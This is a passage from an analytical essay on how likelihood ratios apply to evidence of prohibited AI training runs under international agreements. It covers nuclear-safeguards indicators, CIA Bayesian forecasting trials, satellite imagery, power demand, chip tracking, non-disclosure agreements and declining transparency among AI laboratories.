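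Claims that a sign is necessary also tend to be too strong. Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA Department*, point out that gas centrifuge rotors can be made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, or of carbon fibre, so neither material is essential to enrichment. An analyst who knew only the steel design would give the purchase of maraging steel a probability of 1 under the enrichment hypothesis, and would wrongly clear a country that bought none because it used carbon fibre. If half of all centrifuge programmes use carbon fibre instead, the correct probability is 0.5.

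An analyst also may not see everything that exists. A violator must use the electricity, for example, but the analyst may have no way to measure it. The ratio should therefore use the probability of what the analyst observes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has compiled an encyclopedia of such requirements called the Physical Model. First drafted in the late 1990s with help from member states' experts, it covers the steps by which a state could obtain weapons-usable material. For each step, it lists the equipment, materials and techniques that might reveal that step, and grades each indicator strong, medium or weak.

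Published accounts of the criteria differ. Renda and colleagues, who worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, define the grades by necessity and sufficiency. In terms of probabilities, their definitions look like this:

| Grade | Criterion | Probability if the activity is present | Probability if it is absent | Likelihood ratio when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Necessary and sufficient | 1 | 0 | Unlimited |
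| Medium | Necessary but not sufficient | 1 | *f* | Exactly 1 ÷ *f* |
| Weak | Neither | Less than 1 | More than 0 | Any value |

These grades are a poor guide to diagnosticity. In the first section's invented example, the guards would count as a medium indicator because every prohibited site had them, but their ratio is only 1.25. The written order to hide a training run would count as a weak indicator because most prohibited sites lacked one, yet its ratio is 50. A medium indicator is informative mainly when it is missing, because the absence of something necessary rules the activity out.

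According to Reed and Feldman, who work at two American national laboratories, the grade instead depends on how specific an indicator is to one step of the nuclear fuel cycle. Agency staff and consultants assign the grade by judgement. A grade based on specificity is much closer to a likelihood ratio, because other activities seldom produce a specific indicator. It also seems more workable, since hardly any real indicator is both necessary and sufficient.

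A specificity grade depends on which hypotheses are being compared. Uranium hexafluoride is used in several enrichment processes and in other steps of the fuel cycle, so finding it does little to show which step a state is carrying out. Reed and Feldman note that it would still always interest an inspector, because it is strong evidence of some kind of nuclear work. They propose separate ratings for how necessary an indicator is and how relevant it is to nuclear work in general.

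They would also let the grade vary with the stage of a project. A filament-winding machine can make centrifuge components, so it is a sign of a plant in preparation, but nobody would expect one on the operating floor of a finished plant.

### Asking experts

When a sign's likelihood can't be estimated from counts, history or physics, someone has to judge it. The CIA's trials used a version of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the late 1940s. Experts answer questions separately, a coordinator returns the pooled answers without names, and the experts answer again.

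In the procedure Schweitzer describes, each analyst submitted any news item that seemed relevant to the risk of war. A coordinator merged the items into one list the same day, and by the following day the analysts had independently rated each item. The analysts never met, which saved time and kept forceful personalities from dominating.

Experts estimate how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, not which hypothesis is right. Zlotnick writes in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that an analyst who rates only the evidence has less need to defend her earlier opinions about which hypothesis is right. Asking for counts may help, with a question such as "Of 100 unauthorised training runs, how many would show this?" If a survey has already shown how often the sign appears in civilian work, the experts should spend their time estimating how often it appears in prohibited work.

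Zlotnick found that asking how likely a sign is under each hypothesis can mislead analysts when the sign may influence whether the hypothesis is true. In 1962, President Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. He was trying to deter the Soviet Union, so if his warning had any effect on Soviet policy, it should have lowered the odds of missiles. An analyst who applied the standard question mechanically might raise them instead, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give the warning if missiles were on their way. For such evidence, Zlotnick suggests asking what the odds would be now if they had been even before the warning, and using the answer as the likelihood ratio. An analyst could treat a public threat of sanctions against an AI laboratory in the same way.

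Ratios also go out of date. Zlotnick's example is the Soviet assurance in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Governments change their minds, so such a statement becomes weaker evidence of policy each month. Schweitzer's office dealt with this by dropping older evidence and recalculating from a fixed span of recent items.

The case for trusting expert estimates rests partly on a 1937 study in which Frank Klingberg asked 220 people who knew about world affairs to rate the chance of war within ten years for 88 pairs of states. According to a later account that Schweitzer cites, their answers correlated highly with the sides states took in the Second World War and the order in which they entered it. Klingberg's experts could learn from many earlier wars, but experts on AI agreements have no past violations to learn from. If they all imagine the same kind of violator,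 the fact that their estimates match doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

Some experts also cheat by choosing ratings that will produce the final number they want. A few analysts did this in the CIA's early studies, which printed analysts' names beside their results. Schweitzer's office removed the names from the charts of calculated results and added a separate chart where analysts could publish their hunches under their own names.

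### Small samples and ranges

Suppose the analyst checks 20 civilian sites and none shows the sign. If she sets *f* at zero, the ratio becomes infinite and a single sighting proves guilt. Schweitzer's rule was to replace any zero with a very small number. The sample size limits how small that number can reasonably be.

If the true frequency were 14%, she would still have about a 5% chance of finding no examples among 20 sites. So at the usual 95% confidence level, she can say only that *f* is below about 14%. Even if every violator shows the sign, she can defend a ratio of only about 7. To defend a ratio of 100, she would need to check 299 civilian sites and find the sign at none.

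With few cases on both sides, the uncertainty is much larger. Suppose 3 of 4 comparable secret programmes had the sign, along with 6 of 60 civilian sites. Dividing 75% by 10% gives a ratio of 7.5. But the 95% confidence intervals are 19% to 99% for the secret programmes and about 4% to 21% for the civilian sites. Combining the extremes of these intervals gives ratios from just under 1 to about 26. If she started with a 10% probability of prohibited work, her updated probability could be anywhere from about 10% to 75%.

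Those limits are pessimistic, since both estimates would have to be wrong in the least favourable direction at once. A Bayesian can get a single figure instead by using Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case with the sign and one without it to each sample. This gives 4 out of 6 for the secret programmes and 7 out of 62 for the civilian sites, so the ratio is 5.9 and the probability is 40%. That is a sensible number to bet on, but a reader who sees only "40%" cannot tell that it depends on four old programmes, or that one more case could change it noticeably.

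The analyst should therefore carry the range, as well as the best estimate, through to the final result. Ranges widen quickly when multiplied. Two independent signs, each with a ratio between 2 and 8, have a combined ratio between 4 and 64. She can stop collecting data if her decision would be the same at both ends of the combined range. Otherwise, another twenty cases would help most for the sign with the widest range.

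### When the source is unreliable

An analyst usually learns of an event through a report from an informant, a sensor or an inspector, and the report needs its own likelihood ratio.

Take an event with a probability of 0.9 if the work is prohibited and 0.01 if it is civilian. Seen directly, it would have a ratio of 90. Now suppose that the source reports the event 80% of the time when it has happened (its detection rate) and 5% of the time when it has not (its false-alarm rate). A report can come about in either way, so she adds the two together:

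P(report | prohibited) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725

P(report | civilian) = 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0575

The ratio is now about 12.6. Most of the drop comes from false alarms, because under the civilian hypothesis the event is so rare that six in seven reports of it are mistaken.

A report from this source can never have a likelihood ratio above 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 16, however damning the event. The ratio would reach 16 only if the event happened at every prohibited site and no civilian one. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would lift the ratio only from 12.6 to 15.2, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% instead would lift it to about 40.

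A second source of the same quality raises the ratio to about 65 if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Multiplying 12.6 by itself would give 159, which is too high because two reports of an event cannot be stronger evidence than the event itself, which has a ratio of 90. If the second source only repeats the first, the ratio stays at 12.6.

This calculation assumes that the source makes mistakes equally often under both hypotheses. Deception will break that assumption, and so may an analyst who judges the source by what it reports. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees in 1962 who said they had seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. Analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish were inclined to disbelieve the refugees, so the reports did little to change their minds. The prior odds in Bayes' rule already account for a surprising report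 being less likely to be true, so an analyst who also marks down the source's reliability is counting her doubts twice. She should set the detection and false-alarm rates from the source's record, before she reads the report.

Schweitzer's office told analysts to account for a source's reliability when they chose their probabilities, rather than score it separately. This saved them work but left no record of whether a low ratio reflected a weak sign or an unreliable source.

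### The CIA's trials

The CIA began comparing Bayesian estimates with ordinary judgement in 1967. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes the best-documented trial. In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. On 30 August, six senior analysts from six CIA offices each estimated the probability of an attack during September. Two said 0.20, and the others said 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.85.

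Each week, the analysts estimated the probability of an attack by intuition. They also listed the events that had influenced them, such as the Soviet Union not calling up its reservists, and the lists were merged. Each analyst then estimated how probable each event was if an attack was coming, and how probable it was if not. Because the analysts disagreed about some of the raw reports, they also estimated the probability that each event had really happened. A modified version of Bayes' rule turned these answers into a second series of probabilities, which the organisers compared with the intuitive one.

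The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability had always been lower than the intuitive one, and so closer to the truth. For the sixth, who had started at 0.85, it had always been higher.

This is weak evidence that the method improves forecasts. Six people judged a single event, so any procedure that lowered estimates would have looked good that September. Fisk claims only that the method might serve as a system of accounts, recording how each analyst weighed the evidence. Before the trial, analysts accused each other of ignoring crucial facts and had no way to check. The trial showed that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had treated it as a powerful sign that there would be no war.

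In a longer trial, from late 1973 to June 1974, analysts estimated the chance of a major North Vietnamese attack on South Vietnam. The CIA (1974) reported in its own critique that the analysts' initial attitudes ranged from scepticism to "scarcely veiled hostility". Several complained that the formula was taking their estimates lower than they liked. Their intuitive estimates then fell too, one or two weeks after the calculated ones.

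The critique takes this delay as a sign that people cling to their positions after the evidence has changed, which fits Ward Edwards's finding that people revise their odds too little. The analysts may instead have got used to the numbers they were shown.

The work took most participants between half an hour and two hours a week. Those who concentrated on logistics and tactics thought an offensive was much more likely than those who followed politics did. No major offensive came during the trial, so the CIA could not tell whether the method would have given early warning of one. North Vietnam launched its final offensive the following year.

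Zlotnick anticipated this problem. A warning system has to be judged on how well it predicts sudden changes, but in most weeks nothing changes, so tests on current events will mostly reward whichever method predicts that nothing will happen. Monitors of an AI agreement would face the same difficulty if violations were rare. A long run of correct "no violation" judgements would be little evidence that they could detect a violation.

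### The charge of invented precision

Many analysts dislike this approach because the numbers look more exact than the knowledge behind them, and that complaint has some merit. Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005), in *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, replace the plus and minus marks in a table of evidence with probabilities such as 0.7 and 0.01. Their software starts by giving each linked item a probability of one divided by the number of items in the table, which is 1/7 in their example. They stress that this is only an initial setting, but a reader who saw 0.14 in print couldn't tell where it came from.

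In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) added percentages to the judgements in some of its reports, and letters from A to C for confidence in the sources, to test readers' reactions. According to *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), 128 of the 750 readers surveyed replied. Most of those who replied liked the percentages, though they may have been mostly enthusiasts. Few liked the letters, and the agency dropped them. Several of its own analysts warned that percentages could suggest "a degree of precision not justified by the data at hand". The use of percentages faded within a few years, after its main supporters had left.

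Defenders of numbers reply that an analyst who writes "probably" has made the same guess but hidden it. Zlotnick says that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, and that hiding the disagreement doesn't make it less serious. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on estimates, tried to fix the meanings of such words in a table that Marchio reproduces. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, so readers who followed the table could still take it to mean anything from 63% to 87%, or odds from 1.7 to 1 up to 6.7 to 1.

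That reply is convincing for a single judgement but less so for a chain of them, because numbers, unlike words, can be multiplied, and their errors then compound. If an analyst overstates each of five ratios by 50%, which she could easily do without noticing, the combined ratio will be more than seven times too high. She should say beside each figure whether she counted it, borrowed it, derived it or asked an expert for it.

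She may not need a precise estimate. Suppose an inspection is justified once the probability of prohibited work reaches 50%, and she starts from 10%. She then needs a likelihood ratio of at least 9. If a survey finds the sign at 4% of civilian sites, the ratio is high enough when at least 36% of violators would show it. The experts then only have to agree on whether the true figure is at least 36%.

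## Large clusters, power demand and other physical signs

Most of what an outsider can learn about an AI site is physical: the size of the hall, the cooling equipment, the electricity use, and perhaps the number of chips the owner bought. These signs can be strong evidence that a building is a data centre, as in the earlier comparison of a 10-megawatt hall with a furniture warehouse, but weak evidence about whether the work inside is permitted.

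### A cooling tower on a small plot

Ten thousand H100 chips turn about 10 megawatts of electricity into heat, which operators have to remove from the building. At this scale, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, they use arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building needs only about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have a cooling tower. In a 2018 US government survey that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres had one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

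Suppose that 90% of 10-megawatt data centres on small plots have a cooling tower. (This figure is an assumption, and some sites use air cooling instead.) The likelihood ratio for "data centre" over "ordinary building" is then 0.90 ÷ 0.03, or 30, where 0.03 is the share of comparable ordinary buildings that have a tower. On a building above 18,500 square metres, the ratio would be only about 2. The ratio for a prohibited data centre over a civilian one is 0.90 ÷ 0.90, or 1, because chips give off the same heat whatever they are computing.

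An example with invented numbers shows how much an analyst can learn from the tower. Suppose there are a million buildings on small plots. A thousand of them are 10-megawatt data centres, and ten of those are used for prohibited work.

| Group | Buildings | Doing prohibited work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buildings on small plots | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Buildings with a cooling tower | 30,870 | 9 | 1 in 3,430 |
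| Data centres | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Data centres with a cooling tower | 900 | 9 | 1 in 100 |

Seeing the tower helps someone searching a whole country for hidden sites, because it raises the probability of prohibited work about 29-fold. The increase comes entirely from ruling out shops and offices. Once the analyst knows that a building is a data centre, the probability of prohibited work is 1%, and neither the tower nor a sharper photograph of it changes that.

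The ratio of 30 is also less reliable than it looks, because the survey covered commercial buildings and left out factories, many of which need cooling towers for their own processes. If 30% of the small factories in an industrial district had a cooling tower, the ratio there would be 3. On the other hand, the survey counted any cooling tower, including small rooftop units, whereas a 10-megawatt site has tall arrays on the ground. An image that clearly shows such an array deserves a higher ratio, but the survey does not provide that figure.

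### What satellites can and cannot show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what to look for at sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The main hall is usually the largest building in the area, often with a flat, pale roof. Backup generators look like rows of thin rectangles along its walls. Cooling towers stand in clusters and have large circular fans, and a substation usually has visible transformers. A building of similar size surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse. Most of these features are visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel, in images that private companies sell to anyone.

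Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also uses cooling equipment, backup generators and substations to recognise AI data centres. These features tend to appear together, and a large hospital may have all three, so an analyst cannot simply multiply their likelihood ratios.

A missing feature is weak evidence that a building is not a data centre, because the features vary between sites. Substations may be indoors in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and water-cooled chillers may be indoors almost anywhere. Smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings in cities and show none of the usual features.

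Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has or what type they are. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot see indoor hardware but defends them as an independent check on construction and a basis for broad estimates of capacity, which is compatible with Heim and Pilz's argument. Ordinary cloud data centres also have large halls, generators and substations, so even identifying a site as an AI data centre usually requires other evidence, such as purchase records.

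The Federation's two case studies, of a site in Ajman in the Emirates and the AI company xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, found inconsistencies between commercial announcements and the activity visible from above. Two sites are too few to give a rate, but if well-known commercial projects depart from their announcements, many innocent operators probably do too. The likelihood ratio for "construction does not match the announcement" would then be close to 1, so a mismatch would be little evidence of evasion.

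Software can search far more images than people can. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier for identifying data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are weak evidence, since a classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. But the result is more credible because small sites use ordinary cooling equipment, which gives a physical reason to expect the misses. At 1 megawatt, data centres commonly use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 megawatts, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure for the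 smallest detectable site, about 10 megawatts, rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

They give neither the number of larger sites in Clymer's sample nor the classifier's false-alarm rate, and an analyst searching a country needs both. Among the million buildings in the table, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 9,990 false alarms alongside at most 1,000 real data centres. That list would be too long for her to work with, even if the classifier never missed a data centre. A rate of 0.01% would produce only about 100 false alarms, which she could manage.

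Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellite images as a first filter, and Baker and colleagues think they help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. That seems right, since even a classifier that recognised data centres perfectly would flag the 990 permitted ones along with the ten prohibited ones.

### Power demand

A data centre draws electricity at a nearly constant rate, while demand at most commercial buildings rises and falls with working hours. A constant load of 10 megawatts at an unexplained address would be unusual among a utility's customers as a whole. But once the analyst knows about the load, the proper reference class is customers who use power this way, and the load would not be unusual among them.

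Many facilities use a lot of power around the clock. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated with 70% confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. They thought this was probably too low because their data missed many company-owned and Chinese facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite the estimate, add 137 cryptocurrency mining sites that the US Energy Information Administration has identified in the United States. Their combined capacity is 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock.

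Suppose exactly one of the world's 10-megawatt loads is a prohibited AI cluster. If the only other candidates were the data centres in the 2023 estimate, a load picked at random would have between a 1 in 335 and a 1 in 1,325 chance of being the prohibited one. The mines and factories lower that chance further, as does every permitted data centre opened since 2023. A sign that had some value when few such sites existed can therefore lose it even if violators behave as they did before.

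Power draw is also an imprecise guide to computing capacity, because some chips do more computing per megawatt than others. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page updated in September 2026, estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI expects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts. Computing capacity per megawatt would rise from about 840 H100-equivalents to about 2,290. At half their rated speed, today's Omaha chips drawing 10 megawatts would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 days, while the 2028 mix would take about 10 days on the same power. An analyst who knows the power but not the chips could therefore misjudge how long a violation would take by almost a factor of three.

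Low power demand can be more informative than high demand, because chips cannot run without electricity. A site limited to 0.1 megawatts can power about 100 H100 chips. Running at half speed, they would need more than 600 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the site could not break a limit set at that level alone. But they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under eight months, so the same low demand does not rule out a violation of the draft treaty that bans runs above that size.

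The word "alone" is important here. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several clusters of, for example, 5,000 chips could carry out one large training run together. A site that is too small to break the rule might still be part of a violation. Its own generators could also keep some of its demand out of the utility's records. (Detailed measurements from inside a facility are another matter, because patterns in its power use may help to identify the workload.)

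### Known owners, unknown users

Epoch AI maintains a public dataset of the world's largest AI data centres, compiled from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. It counts nearby buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and run specialised AI hardware. The dataset is probably the best public picture of large AI sites, but outsiders can learn a lot about a building in this way without learning what happens inside.

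The Omaha page estimates the site's computing capacity, power, capital cost ($9 billion) and the models of Google chip it contains. It lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user but marks this "speculative". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". If skilled researchers cannot confirm who uses a famous company's data centre, they are unlikely to discover from the same evidence whether a particular training run there was authorised.

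The dataset is also far from complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The other 85% are at unlisted sites, and nearly all of them are presumably doing permitted work, so an analyst who finds chips at a site learns very little from the fact that it isn't listed. By the 1 ÷ *f* rule, the ratio for the site's absence can hardly exceed 1.2.

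An unlisted 500-megawatt site would deserve more attention than that average suggests, because Epoch AI concentrates on large facilities. It warns that it may miss obscure sites, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. The analyst should therefore ask what share of permitted sites of similar size in the same country is missing from the list.

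She can start assessing the civilian hypothesis by looking at who owns the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, so a large cluster she knows nothing else about most likely belongs to a company. But a company can rent its chips to a defence ministry, and it can break a training limit as easily as a government can.

### Counting the chips

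The same figures leave 4.5 million chips without a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten divide these into 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million held by a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

A million missing chips would be weak evidence of a secret project, because a remainder of that kind would exist without one. Researchers trace chips through public documents and sales records, and small buyers leave fewer of both than big ones. Some chips will be in transit, in storage or broken. The total is also an estimate, and a 5% error in it would change the number of missing chips by about a million.

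The number of untraced chips is useful evidence only when it is larger than honest trade can explain. Suppose, with invented figures, that honest trade leaves an average of a million chips untraced, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300,000. A count of 1.05 million would favour the existence of a secret 50,000-chip project by a factor of only 1.01, even though it is exactly the average count expected with such a project. A count of 1.6 million would favour a 600,000-chip project by a factor of about 7. The count can therefore reveal only projects that are large compared with the normal errors.

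The number of missing chips is more useful as a limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since the cluster cannot contain more chips than are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten put this limit at roughly a million. That rules out a secret project with five million chips, whatever else the analyst believes about the government.

This bound rules out very few violations, however. If the missing chips were all equivalent to H100s, a million of them running at half speed would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 23 days, which would break the most lenient of the proposed limits. The bound becomes more useful as investigators trace the missing chips to their owners. If they traced all but 100,000, the same run would take about 230 days, and the project would have to stay hidden throughout.

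The two kinds of search can support each other. A million H100 chips in one place would draw about 1,000 megawatts, so a violator with that many would need either one very conspicuous building or many smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a cluster of 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, though they cannot rule out a hidden one.

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. Chips are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate, and a violator could spread a training run across several buildings. The chip supply chain is also narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

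A treaty could also make an untraced chip stronger evidence of prohibited work. Owners currently have no general duty to disclose the chips they buy, so undisclosed chips are ordinary. If a treaty required every owner to register AI chips and most complied, unregistered chips would become rare among honest owners. Finding one could then have a high likelihood ratio in favor of prohibited work.

### When size or location does discriminate

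Very large sites are arguably a special case, because few organisations can spend $9 billion on one data centre, as Epoch AI estimates Google has in Omaha. If an analyst finds a site that big and cannot tell whose it is, she can list every company able to pay for it and check their accounts, suppliers and customers. She could not do this for a cluster that fits in a shipping container.

This is a good argument for investigating large sites first. Their size makes checking possible, but only the result of the check changes the odds. Suppose companies own 90% of permitted sites on this scale and governments own the rest, while half of prohibited projects would be inside companies. If she rules out every company as the owner, the odds of prohibited work rise by a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. She still has to distinguish a prohibited government project from a permitted one, which she can't do from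 the building.

A cluster's size can also directly favour the hypothesis of prohibited work, if a violation needs a very large cluster and few permitted sites have one. This depends on the rule. The figures below assume H100 chips running at half their rated speed.

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed to reach it in 30 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 770 | 0.8 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7,700 | 8 MW |
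| 10²⁷ FLOP | 770,000 | 770 MW |

Suppose that 2% of permitted data centres above 10 megawatts could reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a month. If violators always worked that fast at a single site, finding this capacity would have a likelihood ratio of 50. But a violator could take a year and use about 63,000 chips. If 20% of permitted data centres had at least that many, the ratio would fall to 5. It would fall further if violators divided the work among several sites.

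Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, almost every AI data centre above 10 megawatts is large enough to break the rule, so size doesn't help identify which of them has broken it. A violator could also use a site smaller than any that Clymer's classifier found. Cluster size is therefore most diagnostic under the highest limit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to become impractical.

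An unusual location may be better evidence of prohibited work than a cluster's size. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that training a frontier model under the sea would make sense only for a state that cared more about concealment than efficiency, although small commercial data centres do operate underwater.

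Suppose one in 2,000 permitted clusters is in a place with no apparent commercial advantage, compared with one in 50 prohibited clusters. The likelihood ratio is 40, so finding a cluster in such a place would raise a 1% probability that it is prohibited to about 29%. But an analyst who looked only for such locations would miss 49 of every 50 prohibited clusters.

That calculation holds only if the location is rare for permitted work. An outsider may overlook cheap electricity, a cold climate or a regional subsidy, any of which could attract a commercial operator to a remote valley. Permitted defence projects may also accept extra cost for a protected site, so an odd location may not help much in telling them apart from violators. The analyst should look for permitted sites in comparable places before concluding that there is no innocent reason to build there.

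Finally, a treaty can prohibit a facility regardless of what it computes. The draft treaty does this by capping chips outside monitored facilities, so an undeclared hall with 10,000 H100 chips is illegal even if it has only run weather forecasts. The physical signs then bear directly on the accusation, and the cooling tower's ratio of 30 becomes useful. The hall might still contain ordinary servers or cryptocurrency machines instead of AI chips, but an inspector could check by looking inside, without learning what the machines had computed.

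## Secrecy, defence ties and state backing

Many ordinary AI companies hide their plans, sell to armies or take government money. These traits often raise suspicion because chips and cooling towers do not show why someone is running a data centre. But the share *f* of civilian cases that show a sign still limits its likelihood ratio to at most 1 ÷ *f*.

### Non-disclosure agreements

Sociologist Eric Bonds and his student Viktor Newby sent freedom-of-information requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data centre. Of the 31 localities, 25 had at least one non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with a data-centre company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. If 81% of civilian cases involve an NDA, the likelihood ratio for this sign cannot exceed 1.24. Learning that a developer has an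 NDA with county officials could therefore raise a 10% probability of prohibited work to 12% at most.

This calculation treats localities as if they were sites. A county with one NDA may also have data centres without one, so the rate per project could be lower. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) gives the figure as 25 of 31 projects, but the university's own account counts localities. Wisconsin Watch, an investigative news organisation, counted projects instead. It found NDAs in four of the seven major data-centre projects pending in Wisconsin, according to WPR's *4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals*. That rate puts the ceiling at 1.75.

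Officials in the other three Wisconsin communities also kept their projects secret, though nobody there had signed an NDA. In DeForest, officials worked on a proposed $12 billion data centre for months before announcing it. If the analyst describes the sign as "officials kept the project quiet", all seven projects show it, and the ceiling falls to 1.

The agreements often cover details an inspector would want to know. Among these details, Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* lists the size of the development, its energy and water demands, and sometimes the company's name. Culpeper County signed an agreement with an entity named only as "The Company". In Louisiana, Rapides Parish officials signed NDAs for "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel", the code names for a 300-megawatt campus that the Dallas company Applied Digital is now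 building.

Companies can have ordinary commercial reasons for hiding a buyer's name, using a code name and concealing a site's power demand, though an analyst might well find these signs suspicious. Applied Digital's chief executive gave such an explanation in an interview with the broadcaster NPR, which Michigan Public carried. The company's shares are publicly traded, so a planned campus counts as inside information, and the NDA protects local officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. Companies also want to protect trade secrets and keep a bargaining advantage as they go from county to county looking for the best deal. They have these motives whatever the chips will compute.

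Data-centre NDAs may be becoming less common. Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using them with local governments where it builds data centres, according to Bisnow, a property news site. In August, Pennsylvania's governor barred the agencies he oversees from using them on data-centre projects. Another Louisiana parish, West Feliciana, agreed to a $10 billion data centre without any NDAs and posted the full deal on its website.

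If only 10% of civilian projects still used NDAs, the ceiling on the ratio would rise from 1.24 to 10. The ratio itself would rise only if violators kept signing NDAs after most other developers had stopped, and a violator who wanted to blend in would also stop.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

The best-known case of someone inferring secret work from a lack of publications comes from nuclear physics. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942, Flyorov, by then serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign colleagues had responded to the discovery. He found no responses, and he noticed that the leading Western researchers had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to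 Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

The silence was informative because physicists normally published their findings. They had produced nearly a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery, and many were racing to be first. They were very unlikely to have all lost interest at once.

Flyorov was right that Western physicists were building a bomb, but the silence was weaker evidence of this than the story suggests. The war had moved many physicists to radar and other military work, which would also have reduced the number of papers in the journals. And American physicists began withholding fission papers in 1940, well before their government committed to building a bomb, because they feared that Germany would use the results. The silence was therefore strong evidence that Western physicists thought fission had military importance, but only moderate evidence that they were building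 a weapon.

AI developers also used to publish much more than they do now. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training computation and data. The company cited competition and the safety implications of such large models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some of its research papers to protect its competitive position. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) observe in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* that almost all organisations now guard their training data closely. Even Meta and Google, which have released some models for anyone to download, did not release the data used to train them.

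Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured this secrecy since 2023 by scoring AI companies on 100 indicators of transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added companies they had not scored before, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

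The level is more useful to an analyst than the trend. A company with an average score fails to satisfy about 60 of the 100 indicators. If the analyst picks one indicator at random and finds that a laboratory has not disclosed it, *f* is therefore about 0.6 and the ratio can be at most about 1.7. (Some indicators are much easier to satisfy than others, so she should look up the rate for the one she cares about.)

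The next table shows how such a change in habits affects the weight of the same observation as evidence, starting from a 10% probability of prohibited work. The 60% comes from the index, and the other frequencies are invented.

| Usual practice | Civilian laboratories that keep silent | Prohibited projects that keep silent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of prohibited work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
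| Most laboratories publish | 5% | 90% | 18 | 67% |
| Most laboratories withhold | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 14% |

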